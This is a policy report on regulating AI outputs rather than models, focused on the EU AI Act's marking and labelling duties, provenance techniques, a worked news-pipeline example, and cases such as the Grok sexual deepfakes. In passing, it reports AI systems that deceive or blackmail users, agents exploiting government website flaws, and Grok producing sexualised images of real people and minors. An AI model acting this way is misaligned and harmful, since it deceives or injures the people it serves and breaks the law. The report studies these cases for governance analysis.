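# Regulating AI outputs instead of models when content passes through other models, agents and people

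## What it means to regulate outputs, and how an output travels

Regulating AI outputs means placing legal duties on the text, images, audio, video and code that AI systems produce, instead of on the models or the companies that build them. A duty to label fabricated videos is one example. The main example in force is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking what they generate.

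Outputs usually pass between several systems and people. For example, one model drafts a text, another translates it, a person edits it, a website publishes it and strangers copy it. A pipeline is the series of models, agents, people and platforms that an output passes through before someone sees or relies on it, and each hand-over is a hop. The point of use is where a person or institution publishes, sees or acts on the output. A duty that looks simple when the output is generated can be hard to apply several hops later, when the wording has changed and any sign of the output's origin may have gone.

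### Four things a rule can attach to

Debates about AI law often start from a choice between regulating models and regulating their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add the developing company as a third target, which they prefer. Outputs are a fourth. The four targets differ in what triggers a rule. Who must comply does not distinguish them, because every legal duty ultimately binds a person or organisation.

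A company rule applies to a firm because of the kind of firm it is. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act puts transparency and safety obligations on developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists it, with New York's RAISE Act, among the state laws that took effect in 2026. By August of that year, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three US states with statutes on safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for handling the risks of their most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such laws could cover any firm that spends more than a set amount each year on research or computing power, regardless of the characteristics of its individual models. California still defines the developers it covers partly by the models they train, so company rules and model rules overlap.

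Article 55 of the AI Act regulates models. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to reduce that risk, regardless of how customers use the model. Systemic risks are dangers that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have widespread effects, for example on public health, public security or fundamental rights.

A rule on uses restricts AI according to the setting in which it is used. Emotion recognition software infers people's feelings from data such as their faces or voices. The AI Act bans its use in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, but the same software may be lawful elsewhere.

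Whether a rule on outputs applies depends on what the AI produced. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, a business that uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a politician at an event that never happened must disclose that AI made it. The picture is a deep fake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The business does not have to make this disclosure if it uses the same generator to draw a cartoon dragon.

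Rules on outputs still affect the makers of AI. Another part of Article 50 requires a company that offers a generator to ensure, before the product goes on sale, that its outputs will carry machine-readable marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. But they allow a company to build the marking into the model itself, and encourage model developers to do so because it helps the firms that build on their models. An output rule can therefore change a model, though the rule does not limit what the model can do or require anyone to test how dangerous it is.

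### Rules that depend on origin, and rules that do not

Origin-dependent rules apply to content only if AI made or altered it. The EU's marking and labelling duties are the standard example. Origin-neutral rules apply however the content was made. Under defamation law, for example, a false statement that damages a company's reputation can be grounds for a claim whether a journalist or a model wrote it. Similarly, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, no matter who or what wrote the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly note that, among the worst abuses, identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal.

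The distinction affects what somebody has to prove. An authority enforcing an origin-dependent rule must first show that AI was involved, which requires marks, detectors, records or a confession, whereas someone relying on an origin-neutral rule can begin with the statement and the damage.

The two kinds of rule also have different aims. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code drafted for companies that have to comply with Article 50. It states that disclosure is meant to inform people of content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. An accurate AI-generated video may therefore need a label even though a false article written by a person does not.

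The choice is part of a wider disagreement about whether AI calls for new law. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) describe one camp that sees generative AI as a new class of technology that existing regimes cannot handle, and another that would rather adapt existing laws. They recommend that rules target use cases and impact instead of the technical specification of AI systems. Their recommendation is about regulation in general, but it fits origin-neutral rules better than a duty that depends on which tool somebody used.

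### Models, systems, agents and the people behind them

A model is the trained core of an AI product, the part that computes an output from an input. A system is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as the chat window and the software connecting the two. The legal definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are broader. Under them, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". They don't define a model in general, only a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products.

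The boundary matters because different duties apply on either side of it. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a vague boundary can lead the law to assign a duty to the wrong party, place the same burden on two parties, or leave a gap in which nobody can enforce anything.

An agent is software that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, for instance by searching the web, calling another program or sending a message. EU law does not define agents separately. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so the rules for both apply.

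This report refers throughout to two legal roles, provider and deployer. The provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. When a newspaper produces articles with a chatbot it bought, the newspaper is the deployer and the chatbot's vendor is the provider. A company that builds a generator and then publishes with it is both. On the European Commission's reading, a private person who makes deep fakes for fun and posts them on social media is neither, and the same is true of a platform that only carries other people's content.

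EU law treats marking and labelling as separate duties, and neither can replace the other. Providers are responsible for marking, which adds a machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content. Deployers are responsible for labelling, which tells people this visibly or audibly. The European Commission explicitly says that a deployer may not rely on the hidden mark in a deep fake, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool.

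### Ways to tell where content came from

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, such as a statement that AI generated an image, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later tampering. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, the C2PA standard is the only existing technology that can deliver what the EU code describes.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Plain text on a web page cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for it. The code also exempts passages shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which are often too short to mark reliably.

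A fingerprint is a compact signature that a provider computes from an output and stores, so that someone can later compare a suspect file with the stored fingerprints. It adds nothing to the content and can still match after some alteration, but it can identify only outputs whose fingerprints the provider has stored.

Some detectors check whether a text or picture has statistical traits typical of AI output. Bontcheva and colleagues call this forensic detection, and in June 2026 they did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

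Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints all require someone to act when the content is generated or soon after. If nobody did, or if the marks have been lost, a style detector can still be used, but it gives a weaker kind of evidence. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such a detector, which infers that a text resembles model output, with a watermark, which is a signal that someone embedded on purpose.

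### The food-recall example

Suppose that a news site wants to report on a food recall abroad. The case is invented, but none of its steps is exotic.

1. An AI agent sends model A a request for a report on the recall, and model A writes one.
2. Model B, which belongs to another company, translates the report and shortens it.
3. A freelance editor rewrites a third of the text.
4. A news site publishes the article with an AI-generated photograph.
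5. A reader takes a screenshot and posts it on a social platform.

The report names the wrong company.

The published article doesn't show where the mistake occurred. Model A may have named the wrong firm in its original text. When shortening that text, Model B may have cut the manufacturer's name and kept that of a supplier mentioned in passing. Or the editor may have merged two sentences and attributed the recall to the wrong firm.

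By the time the screenshot circulates, model A's sentences remain only in translation, though the choice of facts may still be largely model A's. About two thirds of the wording is model B's, and the rest is the editor's. The photograph has a separate history and was added to the article late. The screenshot is a new image file from the reader's phone, with the article's text now part of the image.

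Phan and colleagues describe a similar path for generated text in general. After generation, the text may be paraphrased, translated, summarized, edited or mixed with other material. It then enters repositories and search indexes, from which it can circulate again. They warn that a watermark that is easy to detect at first may become weak or ambiguous after several such changes.

The output is also used at more than one point. The news site publishes the article, its readers see it, and a shopkeeper acts on it by clearing the wrong firm's products from the shelves. The platform then shows it to more people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that harm from online content often arises from the service that ranks, recommends and spreads outputs, as well as from the model. An error that a few hundred people read on the news site may do most of its damage through the platform's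 feed.

The wrongly named company, a regulator or a careful reader would now want to know whether AI was involved, whose AI it was, and who is responsible for the error.

Anyone who knows the content's full history can answer the first question, whether AI generated it, but someone who has only the screenshot cannot. Even a correct "yes" would not distinguish between an entirely synthetic photograph, a machine translation and sentences that a person has since rewritten. Rules based on origin depend on this answer, and the text and the picture may need separate answers.

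Attribution means establishing which model, agent or person produced a piece of content. A correct detection can still mislead. If a detector finds model B's watermark in the article, it correctly identifies the translator but gives no information about model A. Where a file can carry metadata, companies that sign the EU code must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, but the code only encourages them to name the system and its provider.

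The question of who answers for the error can be partly answered without the other two. The company could sue the news site for defamation over the false statement without first having to show that a model wrote it. But if the site wants to pass the blame back to the editor, or to the firm behind model A or model B, it needs evidence of what the text said at each hop, and the finished article does not contain any.

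## Arguments for and against regulating outputs instead of models

The firm wrongly blamed for the food recall can sue the news site whether or not a model wrote the mistake. Opponents of model regulation want most AI law to work this way, leaving the technology alone and holding people accountable for what they do with it. They usually write about regulating "uses" or "applications", not outputs. Much of their reasoning also applies to outputs, but not all of it supports a duty to mark or label content, because that duty applies only when AI was involved.

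### Hammers, motors and phishing emails

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, Perault (2025) argues that governments should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it. He compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who injures someone with a hammer, but there are no separate rules for how to make hammers. Perault says the internet developed in the same way. US lawmakers put no duties on the protocols beneath websites and email, but anyone who used them to break the law was liable. Fraud, civil rights and consumer protection laws contain no exception for AI, so governments mostly need to enforce them, for example by training prosecutors to build cases against people who misuse AI. Rules on model development would burden start-ups most, because they cannot spare dozens of lawyers, and would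 not change whether a fraudster is liable.

Governments regulate how companies make cars and medicines, so the hammer comparison holds only if AI is more like a hammer than like those products. The machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2024) quotes, gives a reason to think it is. He argues that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm, just as the developer of a web browser or a word processor can't. If the law made creators liable anyway, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. Howard would instead regulate AI in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Andrew Ng, another machine learning researcher, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. *How should AI be regulated?* uses the comparison to argue for regulating the blender and the bomb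 rather than the motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why a model cannot tell good uses from bad ones by itself. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link or attachment, as a colleague's email might. The malicious content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never receives. To prevent a model from ever writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Propaganda raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

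Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences at the places where attackers use the outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing regardless of who or what wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society. For instance, people can no longer treat a realistic video as authentic and have to change how they judge what they see. They also think that developers are morally obliged to bear a share of that burden, although no legal tool makes them do so.

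Regulating models is harder once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because nobody can recall the copies. *How should AI be regulated?* summarises an argument by the journalist Timothy Lee that someone could download such a model and remove its protections. A developer who was liable for what the altered model did might never release the weights. A rule on outputs still applies to whoever publishes an output, whichever copy produced it. But a rule that requires developers to mark what their models generate is weaker for released models, because a developer cannot make sure that every modified copy keeps marking its outputs.

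Recent versions of the argument are about agents. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that current AI cannot be guaranteed to behave as people intend, so governments and companies should put guardrails on its use and consequences. They cite Anthropic's report in October 2026 that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. The example also helps their opponents, because a rule about users' conduct has no obvious target if no user asked for the intrusion.

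A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes a similar criticism of approval before release, that nobody certifying a system can predict what it will do with a tool that does not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, which would go well beyond regulating outputs because somebody would have to keep assessing the system itself.

### Risks that do not show in the output

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with several important points but rejects their blanket conclusion. Some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and deciding where each belongs takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, so the disagreement is about how many risks need attention before anyone uses the model.

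Ball and Ramakrishnan think that the most worrying risks come from the model itself. If a model learns during training to deceive people, it brings that flaw to every later use, and its users will seldom be able to detect it. The users may even be the victims, and a rule about how people use AI does little to protect them from a system that blackmails them. Other dangers may never reach the public as outputs. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or quietly run an unreleased model on the financial markets.

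They also dispute the claim that rules on use impose only a light burden. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, banking or healthcare. It defined "decision" so broadly that small steps towards a decision counted. On their reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement.

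This is a good objection to requiring paperwork before publication, but it does not apply to defamation law, which requires none. The EU's marking duties fall between the two. They cover harmless outputs as well as harmful ones, but a provider can comply by building the marking into its software, without assessing each use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not defend model rules either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly not have been covered. Wang and Barocas, who also distrust technical criteria, would regulate the whole chain of risk in a use case. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead prefer their spending trigger, which they illustrate with a threshold of $1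 billion a year. So someone can accept all of a16z's criticisms of model rules without favoring rules on uses or outputs.

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects to judging AI by its effects one at a time. The abilities that make a system a good tutor also make it useful to criminals, and liability law does not weigh the benefit to students against the harm from crimes. Some harms cannot be attributed to any single product. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, Leicht argues, no decision about one phone or one app would have prevented it. Autonomous agents make the problem worse because some will act on vague instructions or for many people at once, so no person's conduct will fully explain what they did. Leicht would direct policy at the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it and whoever controls the data, computing power and models.

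Leicht openly accepts that some scams and other harms would occur that closer control of outputs could have prevented. It isn't obvious that a country must accept these harms, since it can enforce its fraud laws and also oversee AI developers. Leicht answers that political capital is limited and that the wrong framework uses it up. The point about agents is more persuasive, at least where nobody reviews an agent's actions before they take effect. In the food-recall example, by contrast, an editor and a news site both handled the text, and either could have checked the manufacturer's name.

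### The surveillance objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, worries that regulating use would naturally lead to universal surveillance, because someone would have to check everybody's use of everything. He thinks regulating the technology instead would leave the work of complying to the laboratory and everyone else free.

Dean Ball quoted this passage in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written a year before his paper with Ramakrishnan, and replied that it conflates two approaches. Use rules set out what people may do with AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments or insurance companies. Conduct rules forbid acts such as fraud or theft regardless of the tool. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is a use rule. A manager may lawfully guess an employee's mood from their face, but the same guess may be illegal under the ban if software makes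 it. OpenAI demonstrated a model that made such guesses through a phone's camera on the day Ball was writing. A conduct rule would treat the manager's guess and the model's guess alike. Ball favoured conduct rules, updated where AI makes new crimes possible.

A commenter, apparently Samuel Hammond, whose remarks on AI policy had started the exchange, agreed that conduct rules were better than the EU's approach. But the commenter wrote that these rules were still broader than a computing threshold, and that they had no bearing on whether to use such a threshold to identify the leading laboratories for oversight.

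Ball's distinction is close to the one between origin-neutral and origin-dependent rules, and it answers Mowshowitz only for origin-neutral rules. Police can wait for a victim to report a fraud, but an unlabelled deep fake may produce no complaint because the people who would object don't know it is fake. To find such videos, an authority has to search through a lot of lawful material.

### Harms too severe to address afterwards

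Most rules on outputs take effect after someone has published something or relied on it. That is tolerable for fraud, since a court can order the fraudster to repay the money. SB 1047 was aimed at events that kill large numbers of people or cause more than $500 million in damage, and no court could compensate the victims of such events. Whoever caused one might be dead, bankrupt or impossible to find, and someone who expects to be any of these has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some of the more extreme risks come irreducibly from the model and that regulating a general-purpose system one use at a time is a losing game of whac-a-mole.

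Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, at least for biological weapons, information on how to create pathogens was already on the internet. The hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, and an attacker can also split a task into requests that each look harmless. Guaranteeing that a model never helps an attacker would therefore require it to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

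The strength of this argument depends on what models can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the models of early 2024. The hard steps provide less protection as AI becomes able to coach someone through more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a system, to give early warning of such changes. Their answer also does little to support output rules in particular, because restricting who can buy laboratory supplies prevents an attack without regulating anything an AI wrote. Both sides therefore look beyond the output for protection in the worst cases.

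### The Grok images

Sexual images of real people fall between fraud and catastrophe because a court can punish whoever made one, but nobody can reliably remove it once it has spread.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could type a short request to have its built-in chatbot, Grok, undress people in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the photos were ordinary ones people had posted online, and the victims included politicians, celebrities and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors.

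X's first response resembled the hammer argument, because it held users responsible for the images they requested. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X warned at the start of January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences. British and European regulators pursued the platform rather than its users.

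Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom is mainly examining whether X met its legal duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, so it does not have to prosecute the images one by one. The case reached the decision stage in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X had tightened its age checks, because Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could reach pornography, and Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The same article cites a Reuters report that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented. After nine months, the investigation had led to changes at X, but Ofcom had not ruled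 on whether X broke the law. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission's investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026.

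EU lawmakers had meanwhile added a rule about the tool. The ban on "nudification" has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the text. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

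- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the material. Fines for larger companies go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

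The ban combines the two approaches, since it defines the forbidden tool by what it produces but places a duty on the provider before any image exists. Such a duty is hard to meet because a model can't determine whether the person shown consented. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor had withdrawn, in a footnote, their example of non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule that safety is not a property of a model. A model can prevent these images only by refusing all intimate imagery, which they thought worthwhile, unlike refusing to write any emails. A provider that cannot verify consent now has a strong reason to make the same choice for realistic images of real people. Narayanan and Kapoor still considered child sexual abuse material an exception, since it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

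Early compliance looks poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, although one day is too short to judge enforcement. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Grok's images were about as easy to trace as AI images can be, because the chatbot made them on the platform where people saw them. Regulators were held up because they had to decide what X should have done about the images, and existing law gave them no quick way to do that.

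### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment is an obstacle to American rules on outputs, but mostly not to rules on testing or security. It protects speech from government restriction, with limited exceptions such as defamation, fraud and sexual abuse images of real children. A law that singles out speech for its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Supreme Court said in United States v. Alvarez (2012), the case of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal, that speech does not lose protection just because it is false.

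Kohls v. Bonta applied these principles to election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls makes political parodies, and in 2024 he published a spoof of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. That September California enacted AB 2839, which prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive, digitally fabricated content about candidates in the months around an election. The law required parodies to carry a label. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of the law. He found that it reached well beyond defamation, that the state could rely on less restrictive remedies such as counter-speech, and that the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down. He also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove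 or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

By contrast, a federal district court and then an appeals court refused in 2025 to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law. They refused because Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the statute, which left him without standing to challenge it, and because his fellow plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. Neither court decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

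Courts have said less about whether a chatbot's own words are protected speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal district court in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on the question.

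These cases favour origin-neutral rules. Courts have already adapted defamation law to the First Amendment, so a politician, for example, must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A candidate who can prove that about a fabricated video has a much safer case than a state defending a general ban on deceptive videos. Labelling duties are more likely to be upheld in advertising, where courts often let governments require plain factual disclosures, than in political satire. Perault's advice to enforce existing law is therefore partly a policy preference and partly a description of what American courts will allow. Garcia suggests that claimants could also challenge a product's design instead of the ideas it expresses.

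### Which arguments depend on tracing outputs

Perault's approach requires identifying the person who broke the law, but not the model they used. It works well against a news site or an advertiser with a name and an address, but not against an anonymous account. Howard's proposal has the same weakness, because if a model's creator is not liable for misuse, a victim who cannot identify the user has nobody to sue.

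The scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can block a malicious link without tracing who wrote the message around it. They also propose that companies that host models monitor for misuse and report it, which does require tracing. They suggest that analysts use attacks that have already happened, such as a disinformation campaign, as evidence of what a user intended, so someone has to connect posts found on social media with the account that generated them. Making developers pay for harm also requires tracing, because a claimant has to show whose model was involved.

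Better tracing would weaken Leicht's argument about agents without defeating it. Good records could show which agent sent which message, but not who is responsible when an agent does something nobody told it to do. They would also strengthen Mowshowitz's objection, since records that identify the source of a fraud can also identify the source of a satire.

A regulator can tell whether a company meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger from its accounts alone. Checking compliance with the EU's nudification ban takes little more, because an inspector can type requests into a tool and see whether it reliably produces the forbidden images. Inspectors can't check the labelling duty this way, because they may have only a picture already in circulation.

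## Which steps of a pipeline the law reaches

An inspector who finds a suspicious picture in circulation has to work out who, if anyone, was supposed to mark or label it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act places duties mainly on the provider when a system generates content and on the deployer when it publishes certain kinds of content. It requires little of anyone who handles the content in between or copies it afterwards. China, California and India also place duties on platforms.

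### The provider's duty to mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs and make them detectable. The European Commission treats marking and detection as a single duty, so a provider that embeds a mark but offers no way to detect it has not complied. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Robustness means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks, and interoperability means that it works across different companies' systems. All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, so no provider has to use a technique that does not yet exist.

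The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, C(2026) 5054, interpret the whole of Article 50, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 can demonstrate compliance by following it, though signing does not prove that they comply. In practice the Code is also a benchmark for companies that don't sign it, because the Commission expects them to explain what they do instead, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that authorities may send them more requests for information.

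Most of the best-known developers signed. European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and 192 to the section for deployers. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor its owner SpaceX is on the list.

The Code requires two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, but only a watermark for plain text. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that two layers are needed because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. A signatory may later switch to a single technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as the two together.

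Signatories must also offer a free detector, normally to the general public. They may limit the text-watermark detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. An ordinary reader of the food-recall article may therefore be unable to check its wording for a watermark, even if every company involved has followed the Code.

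Under the Code, marking and detection should withstand alterations that content can undergo in a pipeline, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning. But the same limit of technical feasibility applies, and signatories mostly measure their own success. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no widely accepted benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first rely on internal tests.

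Detection is also fragmented, and IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image to each company's detector in turn. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this for watermarks. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detector, mark content with a public signpost that identifies the detector, build a shared detector, or use a comparable solution.

### The deployer's duty to label

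Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The legal term "deep fake" is broader than the everyday one. According to the European Commission, a picture can be a deep fake even if the person or place in it doesn't exist, as long as it plausibly could, and whatever the deployer intended. A realistic picture of an invented warehouse can therefore be a deep fake if readers would take it for a photograph of a real one. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional get a lighter rule, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work. If a deep fake is both creative and informative, the normal rule applies.

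A deployer does not have to label text on matters of public interest, which include politics, public health and consumer safety, if a person has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. Deep fakes have no equivalent exemption, so a publisher must label a synthetic photograph even if an editor has checked it carefully.

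Each person must be able to notice the label no later than their first exposure to the content. Signatories use the letters "AI", in the EU's icon or an equivalent, and normally place them in the content itself. Where content passes through several distributors, the European Commission wants deployers to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, such as requiring this in contracts. These steps need to protect only the audience that the deployer targets or can foresee.

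### Agents that deal with people

Under a third duty, in Article 50(1), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission reads this as requiring an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it acts for. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will encounter people, it should build the agent to disclose itself whenever such an encounter is reasonably likely. An agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key moments, such as when it asks for authorisation, including when it relies on other AI systems' output.

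The Act mentions only the first of these disclosures, that the person is dealing with AI, so a court might take a narrower view of the duty to name the person behind the agent. Both disclosures also go only to people who deal with the agent. If an agent emails a food manufacturer to ask about a recall, the manufacturer should learn that it is dealing with an agent and who sent it, but readers of the resulting article aren't told either fact.

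### Dates, fines and enforcement

The extension to 2 December 2026 for older systems covered only marking and detection, so deployers have had to label since 2 August. Nobody has to mark or label content that AI generated before 2 August, but public-interest text published on or after that date needs a label even if AI generated it earlier. Much unmarked AI content will remain lawfully in circulation, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person made something.

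Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission says its AI Office is responsible only for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain.

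No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by 5 December 2026. This is weak evidence of how well the rule works, because the marking duty had covered older systems for only three days. In June, Garina predicted that legal uncertainty would last until authorities had built up some practice, because central concepts, such as the line between a deep fake and ordinary editing, depend on the facts of each case.

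### What falls outside

Many of the exclusions follow from the purpose of marking, which is to help people recognise AI content. The European Commission sees no need to mark outputs that no person will perceive. Messages between agents are outside the duty as long as no person perceives them. So are an agent's intermediate reasoning and the web requests it sends. When a studio makes a film or a game in a closed production process, its AI tools have to mark only their final outputs, not every draft. Business systems may also be exempt, but only if their outputs are strictly technical, stay inside the organisation and reach a limited group of professionals.

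Article 50(2) also excludes source code and its comments. The guidelines classify code as something for computers to execute, although people read it too. Code is an output in the sense used here, so the marking requirement does not cover one of the most common products of generative AI.

Providers also do not have to mark the results of standard editing, or of processing that does not substantially change the meaning of the input. The European Commission's examples include correcting grammar, reducing noise, blurring faces and translating text. Summaries need marking, as do paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. Translation is a surprising exemption, because a translator makes many choices and can change the meaning by mistake. The guidelines also seem to treat translation differently for deployers. They give a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of text that does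 not need a label because of the review, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest would need one.

Some people and companies have no duty because of their role. Private individuals lose their exemption once they regularly earn money from AI content. Garina understood the draft guidelines to mean that deep fakes on matters of public interest might need a label even if a private individual spread them. The final guidelines contain no such exception to the exemption, but the provider of the tool must still mark the deep fake.

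Article 50 does not require platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's content to preserve marks and labels, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to. A company that orders an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI isn't a deployer. The Act covers foreign providers if people use their systems' outputs in the EU, but not if an output just ends up there by a route the provider could not foresee.

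Because marking is optional for companies that supply only a model, the provider of the system built on that model remains responsible for marking. The provider may rely on the model's marks, but if they are inadequate, it cannot pass its legal duty back to the model's developer.

The European Commission does not require providers to keep a full provenance chain, meaning a record of where content came from and every change to it. Marking concerns only how content was made, and providers should not process information about its creator for this purpose. This protects privacy, but a provider can comply fully without helping anyone establish which model or person introduced an error.

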